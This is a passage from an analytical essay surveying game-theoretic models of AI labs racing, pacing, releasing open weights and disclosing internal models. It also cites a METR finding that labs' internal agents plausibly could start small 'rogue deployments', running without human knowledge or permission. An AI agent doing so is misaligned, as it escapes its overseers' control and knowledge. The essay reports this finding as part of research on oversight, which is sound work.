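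Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to adopt a common speed would not hold, since each lab would gain by speeding up again. This follows partly from the assumption that labs choose their research shares only once, so none can react to a broken pledge. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, such reactions sustain pacing. But their result assumes that a firm sees immediately what its rival can do, and pacing is harder to sustain if the firm sees this late. Gan's conclusion is therefore more relevant if labs would be slow to notice a breach or unable to change course.

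### What the White House accord could change

Six companies signed the White House accord: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia. The accord lets each company set its own pace. According to Gan, each company is to have internal controls on its models, a team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the results.

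If the accord led every lab to raise its safety share of compute from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. Racing labs would offset part of the benefit by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent, all the remaining compute. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the chance would be 4.1 percent. If the audits instead made safety research more productive, the labs would again speed up, offsetting 26 to 34 percent of the gain.

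Fudenberg and Koh's model gives more reason for hope. Anything that makes the safety threshold rise faster lowers both cutoffs, so effective controls might make pacing possible where only racing was stable before. Labs would develop faster in this model too, but along the threshold, where there is no risk. The results differ because firms in this model can settle on a safe speed and respond to each other, while Gan's labs always face some hazard and fix their speed in advance.

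Other measures would change the rewards of the race. In Tan's example, guaranteeing the follower 40 percent of the value would raise the threshold for deployment from 12.5 to 62.5, the level at which the two players' combined expected payoff becomes positive. A deposit that a company forfeits if it deploys without safety certification could have the same effect, but it would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe, and Tan concedes that nobody could post that much against global ruin. Sharing the prize also addresses the cause that Gan finds most important when the risk is high. In Gan's model, publishing all findings immediately and in full would also remove the contest.

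### Whether restraint protects incumbents

Fudenberg and Koh cite critics of intervention, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warn that it could mainly protect established firms and their profits. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, pacing is not profitable in itself. Without any hazard, pacing would reduce each firm's value in the example to 0.4, compared with 0.5 from racing. At a hazard of 0.75, pacing is worth 10 percent more than racing, but only because the firms are more likely to survive. This does not settle the critics' concern, because the game has no prices and no new firms can enter.

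Gan's model gives the critics some support. Going from three labs to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent and raises each remaining lab's chance of the prize from a third to a half. A rule that kept competitors out could therefore be defended as a safety measure and also be very profitable for the labs that helped write it. Gan notes that the accord's regular standard-setting meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and argues for distinguishing standards on pace and safety from agreements on prices or output.

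The form of restraint also affects whether the leader keeps its advantage. A rule that slows all labs equally preserves that advantage. But under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing profile, a leader at the threshold waits there while its rival develops at full speed and catches up. Similarly, if no lab could go more than a set distance beyond what safety research supports, smaller developers would be free to catch up and the leading lab would lose its lead.

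## When developers release their weights

A limit on how far a lab may get ahead helps smaller developers catch up because it holds back the leader. Published weights also help them catch up, but the leader chooses to release them and cannot take them back. In a Markov game, a release is therefore an action that changes every developer's future position, including the leader's own.

### When opening a model pays

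In Mladenovic and colleagues' model, developer i gains δᵢ from the community when it opens its model, and each rival j gains the spillover Δᵢⱼ. The developer's payoff is its own position minus that of its best rival. Opening therefore pays if δᵢ is larger than the resulting rise in the best rival's position. If everyone else is closed, that rise is

maxⱼ (dⱼ + Δᵢⱼ) − maxⱼ dⱼ,

where dⱼ is the position rival j reaches by its own work.

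The numbers in this example are invented. Developer 1 is at 12 and developer 2 at 10, and each would gain 1 from the community. Developer 2 would gain 2 by learning from developer 1's model, while developer 1 would gain only 0.4 by learning from developer 2's. Developer 1's payoff is as follows, and developer 2's is the same number with the opposite sign.

| | 2 stays closed | 2 opens |
|---|---|---|
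| 1 stays closed | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 1 opens | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Developer 1, the leader, loses 1 by releasing its weights, and developer 2, the follower, gains 0.6 by releasing its own, whatever the other does. So in the only equilibrium, developer 1 keeps its weights closed and developer 2 releases them.

The starting positions cancel out of this comparison. With two developers, opening is worthwhile if δᵢ is larger than Δᵢⱼ, so the choices would be the same if developer 1 were at 100. Being behind matters only because it usually reduces the spillover, since a leader has little to learn from a weaker model. Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that trailing developers have more reason to open. This conclusion depends on the leader having little to learn, but a trailing developer with an unusually efficient training method might teach the leader a great deal.

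The paper measures the benefit to society by total scientific progress, which leaves out any harm from misuse. By that measure, society would do better if both developers released their weights, because their positions would then add up to 26.4, compared with 23.4 in equilibrium.

With three developers, a release can also help a rival whose position does not affect the releasing developer's payoff. Suppose developer 3 is at 9 and would gain 3 from developer 2's release. If only developer 2 releases its weights, developers 1, 2 and 3 end up at 12.4, 11 and 12. Developer 2 falls from second place to third, but its payoff rises from −2 to −1.4 because the payoff depends only on the distance to the leader. A company that sells access to its models would mind losing second place, so this payoff probably overstates the benefit of releasing weights.

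A third developer can also make partial openness the best choice. Suppose the leader is at 12 and would gain 1 from full openness, which would help the developer at 10 by 0.5 and the developer at 9 by 3. If the leader opens 40 percent of the way, it reaches 12.4 and both rivals reach 10.2, so its lead grows from 2 to 2.2. Beyond that point the third developer is the strongest rival and gains three times as fast as the leader, so full openness would cut the lead to 1. With only two developers, the payoff changes at a constant rate with openness, so either full openness or none is always at least as good as anything in between.

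Mladenovic and colleagues also prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether the all-or-nothing game has a deterministic equilibrium in which at least one developer opens. An efficient method would also solve 3-SAT efficiently, which nobody has managed to do. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a long list of logical conditions can all hold at once. The result matters little in practice for AI developers. The proof uses players that lose ground when others open, an unusual effect for a release, and the problem is hard only with many players. Twelve developers have 4,096 combinations of choices, which a computer can check one by one. If developers may open partially, a deterministic equilibrium always exists.

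### Why one firm opens one model and closes another

The same comparison applies to each model a hybrid developer owns. Suppose its newest model is at 12, an older one is at 10, and its rival is at 8. A rival that receives the weights of a better model closes half the gap to it, so the rival would gain 2 from the newest model and 1 from the older one. If the community's contribution is worth 1.5 for the newest model and 1.2 for the older one, the firm should open the older model and keep the newest closed. Once the rival reaches 10 on its own, opening the older model no longer helps it.

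Income gives the firm another reason to treat its models differently. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, study a developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist that fine-tunes it for a particular field. The developer chooses an openness ω, from just above 0 (paid access only) to 1 (everything public, with no restrictions on use). The specialist then decides how much to improve the model, which costs it less if the model is more open. If α₀ is the model's performance before the specialist's work and α₁ its performance afterwards, the developer's payoff is

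[εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − c(1 − ω)α₁.

Here ε is the reputation the developer earns from an open model, δ is its share of the income from a closed one (not the community benefit above), and c is the cost of running the model for customers. The middle term is the cost of documenting a model and releasing it safely, which rises with its performance. The specialist's best improvement is ω[1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω]/2.

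In the full model, the two firms negotiate δ. If we instead fix δ at 0.5 and set ε to 0.6 and c to 0.1 (invented values), the developer's payoffs are as follows.

| | Paid access only | Half open | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model (α₀ = 0.2) | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Strong model (α₀ = 0.6) | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

The weak model earns little until somebody improves it, so the developer releases its weights. The strong model already sells well, and releasing its weights would give up that income. Qiu and colleagues find the same tendency in general and give the example of Google, which publishes weaker models and sells access to stronger ones. Their game has no rival developer, so it explains this pattern without assuming that developers fear helping competitors.

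Qiu and colleagues built the model to study regulation. The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but what counts as open source is still in dispute. In the model, a developer pays a penalty unless its openness reaches a threshold set by the regulator. If the penalty is 0.2 and half openness is enough, the developer of the strong model opens it halfway, because that yields a payoff of 0.09 and keeping it closed yields 0.04. If full openness is required, opening the model yields only 0.03, so the developer keeps it closed and pays the penalty. The stricter definition therefore leads to less openness. Neither definition affects the weak model, which is fully open anyway. This agrees with the paper's broader finding that a model's initial performance determines whether raising the penalty or the threshold changes what its developer does.

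### From a single choice to a repeated game

To repeat Mladenovic and colleagues' game, we make the positions part of the state. A release then moves the game to a new state, in which developer i's position is

dᵢ′ = dᵢ + gᵢ + δᵢaᵢ + Σ Δⱼᵢ(s)aⱼ,

where gᵢ is its own progress during the period, aᵢ is its openness, and the sum runs over its rivals. Spillovers now depend on the state s, since a developer learns more from a model that is further ahead of its own. As before, the state also includes the best model with public weights.

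Whether a developer releases its weights can then depend on its lead. Suppose that both developers make equal progress by their own work, the follower never opens, and the leader has a new model to release in every period. Each release halves the leader's existing lead and then adds 1 to it. A release raises a lead of 1 to 1.5, and the next raises it to 1.75, but a release cuts a lead of 4 to 3. A leader that wants the largest possible lead therefore opens when it is less than 2 ahead and stays closed when it is more than 2 ahead. A firm may thus switch between open and closed even if its goal stays the same.

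Keeping the best public model in the state also avoids the assumption that spillovers from different releases are independent. Mladenovic and colleagues make this assumption when they add up the spillovers from all releases, though they suggest relaxing it. If a model at level 10 is already public, a second release at level 10 gives rivals little they could not already use. One developer's release can therefore remove another's main reason for withholding a similar model. It may also reduce the benefit of releasing that model, because the community has less reason to work on it.

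In a repeated game, a developer can also accept a loss now for a gain later. Suppose a release costs 3 in income this period and adds 0.5 to income in every later period. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the later income is worth 4.5 today, so the developer releases its weights. With γ at 0.8, it is worth only 2, and the developer keeps them closed. A one-shot model represents such future gains as a single number, δᵢ, and doesn't explain where they come from.

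### Keeping customers who could leave

A developer's future income depends partly on whether its customers stay. In the two-period game of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, an incumbent sets a licence fee and an openness level, and a company called the deployer adapts the incumbent's model for its own users. An entrant offers a competing model in the second period. By then the deployer has learned how to adapt the incumbent's model, so continuing with that model is cheaper, an effect the paper calls a data flywheel. But the incumbent's published tools and documentation also make the entrant's model cheaper to adapt.

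Suppose that complete disclosure by the incumbent would save the deployer 4 when it switches, and that partial disclosure would save proportionally less (these numbers are also invented). All else equal, the deployer stays as long as its experience with the incumbent's model saves it at least as much as the disclosures would. The incumbent's best strategy then depends on how much the deployer learns.

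- If experience saves only 0.5, the incumbent can keep the deployer only by being at most one-eighth open, which would cost it too much business now. It opens fully, charges a high fee and accepts that the deployer will leave. The paper calls this strategy Harvest.
- If experience saves 2, the incumbent can keep the deployer by being half open. It still charges a high fee, and this is Defend.
- If learning is stronger still, a low fee is worthwhile. The deployer then uses the model more and learns more. If its experience comes to save 3.6, the incumbent can be 90 percent open and still keep it. This is Dominate.

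As learning gets stronger, openness therefore first falls and then rises. Because customers learn from using different products at different rates, a developer could open one product and restrict another.

A law that requires full openness changes nothing for an incumbent that is already harvesting, but an incumbent that would have chosen Dominate switches to Harvest. It can no longer keep the deployer, since 3.6 is less than 4, so it has no reason to charge a low fee. The higher fee may discourage early adaptation more than openness encourages it. The paper calls the result an openness trap if this loss exceeds the later gain from easier adaptation of the entrant's model. The trap can disappear if deployers can take their experience to another model.

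Subsidies can also backfire. If the government pays part of the deployer's cost of using a model, an incumbent may switch from Dominate to Defend, raising its fee by more than the subsidy and becoming less open. With other incumbents, a small subsidy helps everybody in the model.

These conclusions depend on how much of a deployer's experience is specific to one model, and the game provides no estimate. The paper cites Hugging Face's count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. This shows that many people adapt open models, but not how hard it would be for them to switch.

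### What the Hugging Face data show

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate a dynamic model of openness from data. The state is the quality of every model, and developers play a Markov perfect equilibrium. More openness attracts more downstream developers, whose fine-tuning methods, bug reports and usage patterns help the owner build a better next model, which then attracts more users.

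The data cover 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025. Jamison and Yu measure adoption by the number of developers who built on a model each month, as recorded on Hugging Face. They measure quality with a benchmark index from 0 to 1. For openness, they score each model's weights, licence, data, architecture, fine-tuning and inference at 0, 0.5 or 1, and average the six scores.

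Jamison and Yu's first regression relates adoption to openness and quality. One more unit of openness changes the logarithm of the ratio of a model's market share to the share of developers who use none of these models by 6.45 − 14.92q, where q is quality. The estimated effect on adoption is positive for the median model, which has a q of 0.17, and becomes negative above a q of about 0.43. Jamison and Yu suggest that openness is worth less to users of strong models because most people can't run such large models themselves.

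A second regression, on 62 pairs of successive models, gives a transition rule. Apart from a constant for each owner and a chance term, the quality of the next model is

q′ = 0.51q + 0.0005E + 0.034 ln(size),

where E is the number of downstream developers and size is the number of parameters in the next model. A hundred more downstream developers thus go with a quality level 0.05 higher. This is a substantial effect for a popular model, but the average E in this part of the data is only about 24, which adds 0.012. The estimate is also statistically weak, and the regression cannot rule out that good developers both attract users and build better models.

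Jamison and Yu's main finding is that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost. If so, developers must expect later benefits to cover the rest. This is plausible, but it relies heavily on calibration. They have no data on what openness costs a developer, so they infer the cost by assuming that developers chose how open to be to maximise their payoffs.

Jamison and Yu first assume that each adopter is immediately worth 2.5 to the developer, ignore the future, and find the cost that best explains the observed openness. They then hold this cost fixed and estimate how much of it the immediate and later benefits cover. This second step puts the immediate value of an adopter at 0.03, about one-eightieth of the value assumed in the first. They report that repeating the steps until the two values agree is numerically unstable.

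Starting from 1 or 5 instead of 2.5 changes the main cost parameter from almost zero to 211. The immediate value is again far below the assumed one, and the model still cannot explain the data without later benefits. This gives some support for the direction of the result, but not for its size. The later benefit is also hard to separate from the immediate one, because both depend on the same effect on adoption, which is multiplied by the quality of the next AI model and some constants to get the later benefit.

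The study also leaves out closed models. It can therefore help explain why a developer that publishes weights chooses a more or less open licence, but it is weaker evidence about why Meta or OpenAI keeps its best model closed.

### If every lab published everything

In the models so far, a rival's gain hurts the developer that releases its weights. In Gan's model of three racing labs, this gain would make everyone safer if every lab published all its capability findings at once. All labs would then work from a single frontier, and its speed would depend on their average research share.

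If one of the three labs does slightly more research, the average rises by only a third as much. Every lab arrives earlier by the same small amount, so the lab's chance of winning stays at one third. With separate frontiers, only the added hazard was a third of what it would be if all three labs sped up. Here the benefit of arriving earlier is also a third, so the lab faces the same trade-off as the three labs together.

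The labs therefore slow to the pace of the common rule. Economists often worry that firms will do too little research if competitors can copy the results, but in this model the weak incentive to do research slows a dangerous race.

Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short: they come with a delay, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what domestic labs publish. Even a short delay matters. A lab that publishes four months late, and so arrives four months before two level rivals, has a 40 percent chance of winning the prize in Gan's contest instead of 33 percent. Private research brings back the incentive to race for the same reason.

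Published weights also differ from published findings, because they don't fully show how to train a better model. Gan assumes that labs publish and asks how fast they would then go. If labs could choose whether to publish, a leader that cares about its lead would usually refuse, for the reason given in Mladenovic and colleagues' two-developer case, so somebody would have to require publication and check that it was complete.

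### Who gains from a release besides rivals

Gan's hazard is the danger that developers lose control of AI. It does not include harm caused by people who download a model and misuse it. Restricting a model may delay those people, but it also delays people who would use it for defence.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this with three groups. Sophisticated attackers may steal a model, build their own or find a similar one elsewhere. Defenders, such as software maintainers, may also find a substitute, but perhaps more slowly. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is public. If a group finds substitutes at rate λ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt), and a release adds to the group's capability only if it has none. With Commey's illustrative rates and equally useful models, the effects after one year are as follows:

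| Group | Rate λ | Chance of having a substitute | Share of the model's capability that release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | about 0 | about 0% | about 100% |

Releasing weights thus helps defenders more than sophisticated attackers, but it helps opportunistic attackers most. Whether release is a good idea depends on how much harm each group can do or prevent.

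Commey compares four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. The safeguards do not stop experts, who can remove them, but they deter some casual misuse. Early access works only if defenders put the model to use before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders do so at rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the probability is

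μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the sophisticated attackers' rate. With a μ of 2.5, a λ of 0.95 and a one-year head start, it is 70 percent. With slow defenders (0.5) and fast attackers (4), it is 11 percent, and a longer head start barely helps.

At the illustrative values, early access for defenders does best and open weights with safeguards are a close second. Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of values. Open weights with safeguards were best in 44 percent of them, early access in 31 percent, controlled access in 18 percent and minimal restrictions in 7 percent. These percentages are not probabilities, and they change with the range of values allowed. Controlled access rose to 32 percent when Commey widened the range and fell to 8 percent when he narrowed it. Commey's model is most useful for identifying what a developer would have to measure before a release, above all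 how fast each group could get an equivalent AI model elsewhere.

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, a lab decides when a defender and an attacker receive its new model. The two then play a zero-sum stochastic game over software vulnerabilities. The main result is that giving both sides the model at the same time does not help the defender, but giving it to the defender earlier does. The defender has more to do because it must find a flaw, write and test a patch, and wait for users to install it, while the attacker needs only one working exploit. A better model speeds up both sides' work but does not make users install patches faster.

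The attacker in this game can get the new model only when the lab releases it publicly. If another developer has already published an equally capable model, the head start disappears, so the value of one developer's caution depends on what the others have released. In Commey's model, a competitor's open release would be another source of substitutes. If it added 1 to both groups' rates, the share of capability that a second developer's release adds after a year would fall from 39 to 14 percent for sophisticated attackers and from 50 to 18 percent for defenders.

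Neither model explains why a company would choose the policy that is best for society. A developer that seeks only profit does not count the losses of its rivals and the public.

### Which of these models are Markov games

Only two of the seven models contain a Markov game. The others supply parts for one.

| Model | Who chooses | What carries over | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mladenovic and colleagues | Any number of developers | Nothing | One-shot game |
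| Qiu and colleagues | A developer and a specialist | Nothing | One round of moves in sequence |
| *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* | An incumbent, an entrant and a deployer | Experience and published knowledge | Two-period game |
| Jamison and Yu | Owners of open models | Quality of each model | Markov game |
| Gan | Labs that each fix one research share | Capability, compute and safety knowledge | One-time choice with a dynamic payoff |
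| Commey | A planner | Which groups have access | Decision problem |
| *The Oracle's Gambit* | A lab once, then a defender and an attacker | Progress on each vulnerability | Zero-sum Markov game after the lab's choice |

None of the seven papers puts a frontier lab, a hybrid developer and an open-source project into a single Markov game, as the invented example with F, H and O did. Jamison and Yu's game has the right structure for the developers' side, but its players compete only through open models. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, the players are the users of a model, and the one lab has no competitors. Mladenovic and colleagues' game could represent all three kinds of developer by giving them different community benefits and spillovers, but it ends after one choice.

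A game with all three could use Mladenovic and colleagues' positions as its state and add Jamison and Yu's feedback from users to the transitions. The chance of a catastrophe would have to depend on both the best public model and how fast the frontier lab moves, and what all the developers had published would determine each group's access to substitutes. The hardest numbers to obtain would be δ and Δ, the gains to a developer and to its rivals from the same release. A developer's decision to release its weights depends on which is larger, but Jamison and Yu's data are relevant only to δ.

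## Hidden capabilities and delayed observation

In nearly all the games so far, every player sees the whole state, including its rivals' capabilities. Real developers know their own internal models but have to guess at their rivals'. When a rival publishes a model's weights, they can measure that model's capabilities exactly.

### Adding observations to the game

A partially observable stochastic game (POSG), also called a partially observable Markov game, is a Markov game with two more parts:

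- for each player i, a set of possible observations oᵢ;
- an observation rule O(o₁, …, oₙ | s′,a), the probability that the players observe o₁, …, oₙ when the joint action a has led to state s′.

In each period the players act, chance draws the next state and then the observations, and each player sees only its own observation. If every observation reveals the full state and everyone's actions, the game is an ordinary Markov game. *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* (2011) also distinguishes games in which only one player sees everything. A closed lab is roughly in that player's position when it competes with a project that does all its work in public.

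Players' actions may affect what they observe. *Inaugural MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2025* (Patino, Redder and colleagues, 2025) describes a cybersecurity game, used to test AI agents, in which a defender learns the condition of the network only by spending a turn monitoring it. A modeller could likewise treat inspections of AI labs as actions that use resources and improve later observations.

A policy can no longer be a function of the state, because the player doesn't know the state. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore writes it as πᵢ(aᵢ|hᵢ), where hᵢ is everything that player i has done and observed so far. The latest observation alone is usually not enough. Suppose lab B's best released model is at level 10, and lab A thinks there is a 50 percent chance that B has a stronger one in-house. If B has one, it releases it in any given quarter with probability 0.4. After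 a quarter without a release, A's estimate falls to

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 37.5 percent,

and after three such quarters it is 18 percent. All that A can see is still a model at level 10, but A has less reason to hurry than it had at the start.

### Beliefs about beliefs

If B's release habits were fixed, A could replace its history with its belief, the probability it assigns to each possible state. A's problem would then be an MDP whose states are beliefs. But B chooses when to release, and if it knows that quiet quarters make A relax, it may hold its model back. If B lowers its release probability from 0.4 to 0.1, one quiet quarter lowers A's estimate only to 47 percent. A's inference depends on B's policy, and B's policy depends on what B expects A to infer. B is also unsure about A's internal models, so to predict B's next move, A has to estimate what B has observed of A and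 what B has concluded from it.

Hidden capabilities and delayed observation make the game much harder to solve. We can no longer work backwards from the last period, because the best action there depends on beliefs, and those beliefs depend on earlier policies that we have not worked out yet. A policy must also cover far more situations. A developer with 18 actions that receives one of three signals about its rivals each quarter has 54⁴, or about 8.5 million, possible histories after a year, whereas the earlier three-developer game had 500 states.

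### When progress shows up late

Fudenberg and Koh avoid most of this difficulty by assuming that information arrives late but is always accurate. In an extension of their two-firm game, a model becomes public a fixed time L after the firm builds it. Until then, it earns no profit, adds nothing to the risk of disaster and is hidden from the rival. Both firms know that both have been pacing up to time 0.

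Suppose firm 1 secretly starts to race at time 0. Its extra capability starts to reach the market at time L, when firm 2 notices and starts to race too. Firm 2's faster progress reaches the market only at time 2L, so firm 1 pulls ahead between L and 2L and then keeps a lead of (1 − g)L, where g is the speed of safety progress.

Let B(L) be the value of this plan to firm 1. We count from time L, since profits before then are already fixed, and divide by the profit that the firm is earning at that moment. With a constant hazard λ above the safety threshold,

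B(L) = (1 − e^(−kL)) / k + e^(−kL) / (r − α + β + λ), where k = r − α + βg + λ.

The first term is income earned while firm 2's products still reflect its slower pace, and the second is income from the race that follows. As before, r is the discount rate, and α and β measure how a firm's profit responds to its own capability and its rival's.

With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and λ = 0.75, k is 2.25 and the formula becomes

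B(L) = 0.4444 − 0.0808 e^(−2.25L).

Continuing to pace is worth 0.400.

| Lag L | Firm 1's lasting lead | Value of racing unseen | Does pacing hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.364 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.380 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.393 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.403 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.418 | No |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.436 | No |

The two values are equal at a lag of about 0.27, where the lead is about 0.13. One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. If that is ten years, as in the earlier conversion, pacing survives a lag of up to two years and eight months. If it is one year, the limit is about three months, though an r of 3 would then mean an implausible discount rate of 300 percent a year.

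The three cases in Fudenberg and Koh's Proposition 4 depend on the same two hazard cutoffs that separated racing from pacing when firms could see everything. With these parameters, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

- Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at every lag, because racing is worth more even if the rival reacts at once.
- Between the cutoffs, pacing holds up to a maximum lag, which grows with the hazard. It is 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6 and 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9.
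- At or above the upper cutoff, pacing holds at every lag. Even if the rival never reacted, racing would be worth only 1/k, which is 0.370 at a hazard of 1.2.

(If the hazard rises with the distance above safety, the middle case also requires that it never reach the upper cutoff.)

Joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag. In the middle case, the strategies that support pacing depend on past play. Each firm paces as long as it has always paced and everything it has seen of its rival is consistent with pacing. Otherwise it races. This threat to race is credible, although the proposition is about Nash equilibria, which don't require credible threats. A firm that gives up one unit of capability lowers the logarithm of its profit by 2 and avoids at most 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 of accumulated hazard, so after a breach it does better to race, whatever capability its rival may be hiding.

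### When a firm cannot tell whether its rival has stopped

With a fixed lag L, a firm always knows what its rival was doing L ago. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead let news arrive after a random delay. Two firms advance at full speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. Only development creates danger, so the danger ends when both have stopped. A firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped but the news hasn't arrived yet. The paper uses perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each firm's strategy is a best response given its beliefs, and beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

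If news is slow, a firm that stops alone loses ground for too long before its rival follows. Let ω be the rate at which news arrives, so that the average delay is 1/ω. In an example with the exponential profit function and a constant hazard, racing forever is an equilibrium when ω is below

rα / (λ − α + β).

With r = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and λ = 1, the threshold is 1/15, which corresponds to an average delay of 15 units of time. This is very lenient, since racing causes a disaster after one unit on average. The threshold is lenient because the discount rate is low. A safe future is worth 10 per unit of current profit and racing forever is worth about 1.2, so stopping is worthwhile even if the rival is slow to notice. When news arrives faster than the threshold, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, although each would prefer to stop second.

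### What outsiders knew in 2026

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the gap between internal and released models comparable to Epoch AI's series on open and closed models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes public knowledge as particularly limited for systems that companies use only internally.

The best-documented case is Anthropic's Mythos Preview. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) notes that Anthropic used the model widely in-house late in its development and reported an average fourfold productivity gain among staff who used it. Anthropic also published benchmark results and described a leap in cyber capabilities before releasing the model. Rivals learned about the model before they could use it only because Anthropic chose to tell them.

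The gap between developers' internal and released models could widen. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 interviewees gave a clear view on whether labs would release models capable of AI research. Half expected labs to keep them internal, and 20 percent expected public release. One predicted that labs would sell cheaper models distilled from a base model that they never release. The sample is small, but if labs do keep these models internal, their released models will be a poor guide to their internal capabilities.

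For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the research organisation METR received access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how these companies used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but not to make them highly robust.

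Both the Mythos case and METR's findings conflict with the assumption that a model has no effect before its release. If an unreleased model speeds up its developer's research, a firm that races in secret builds a larger lead than (1 − g)L, and pacing breaks down at a shorter lag. If the model is dangerous before release, racing in secret exposes the firm to risk sooner, which favours pacing. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

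### Changing what rivals can see

In a POSG, an audit or a disclosure rule changes the observation rule. Suppose deployment still takes L, but firm 2 learns of firm 1's internal progress immediately. Both firms' extra capability then reaches the market at the same time, so racing is worth B(0) = 0.364, and pacing holds however long deployment takes. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten the observation lag.

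This works only if the information reaches the rival, or someone else who can respond to a breach. California's SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the EU's code of practice calls for a description of how developers use a model, including in building other models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what developers should disclose about internal deployments or what they should make public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that internal systems may fall outside the rules altogether because the line between exempt research and regulated deployment is blurred. The quarterly interval is a smaller problem, since three months on the ten-year scale is a lag of 0.025, at which racing unseen is worth 0.368, still well below 0.400.

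METR's exercise shows that voluntary access falls far short of the access the model gives its embedded evaluator. Companies could withdraw silently before approving the use of their information, so an outsider could not have distinguished a company that withdrew from one that never took part. They could also redact non-public details. METR tried not to invite salient comparisons between companies, which helps to keep their cooperation but withholds the information a rival would most want. It tentatively plans a similar exercise in late 2026. Outside auditors under the White House accord would also face the question of whom they may tell about their findings.

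Charnock and colleagues propose disclosures on capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, with benchmark scores for internal models after every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They warn that revealing a large shift of compute towards internal use could make competitors speed up their own AI research, so they would give such details only to regulators or to third parties bound by confidentiality. This confidentiality protects against a panic, but it also removes the deterrent in the lag model, because rivals never see the breach. An evaluator could keep the details private and preserve the deterrent by publishing only whether each lab is within an agreed limit, since a rival that is willing to pace needs to know little else.

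*Could Internal Model Transparency Tame the AI Race*, an essay on LessWrong, makes the more radical proposal that any lab using a model internally should have to let researchers at rival labs use it too. This would change the transition kernel as well as the observations, since rivals could do their own research with the model. A lab would gain less from automating AI research first, but the essay concedes that overall progress would probably speed up in the short term as laggards rejoined the race. It also doesn't settle how to stop labs from giving rivals weakened versions.

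Without such rules, disclosure is a strategic action. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists motives economists have proposed, including showing strength and persuading cautious competitors to drop out. A lab that announces an impressive internal model may be trying to discourage its rivals, so they should not treat the capabilities it announces as a random sample of those it has.

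### When more information adds danger

*Racing to the Precipice*, an early model by Armstrong and colleagues, gave a reason to doubt that transparency helps. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) recounts, it compared teams that know nobody's ability, only their own, or everyone's. In a version with two teams, each team's ability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each team chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1, and losing is as bad for it as a disaster. The team with the higher ability minus precautions wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's precautions.

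If neither team knows its own ability or its rival's, both choose precautions of 0.5, because a small increase from there would lower a team's chance of winning by as much as it would raise safety. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent. If both teams know both abilities, the weaker team drops all precautions and the stronger can take precautions only up to the size of its lead. A lead of 0.8 leaves a 20 percent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 leaves a 90 percent chance. The average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67 percent.

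But the chance is also 67 percent if each team knows only its own ability. Each team then takes precautions equal to half its ability, and the winner's ability averages two thirds, so its precautions average one third. All the added danger here comes from teams learning their own ability. Since developers already know their own models, the example is a weak argument for keeping them ignorant of each other's, although it suggests that revealing a near tie is dangerous.

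Fudenberg and Koh's stopping game contains a stronger counterexample. Suppose each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. Faster news helps a firm that stops first, because a rival that is willing to stop will follow sooner. But faster news also reduces what a firm loses by racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and neither firm stops if both wait for that proof.

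With the parameters above, suppose each firm believes there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news takes 3 units of time on average, willing firms stop together immediately in one equilibrium and race forever in another. If the delay falls to 1.5, waiting for proof becomes so attractive that willing firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. Stopping first without proof is worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.56.

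## How well the model describes real developers

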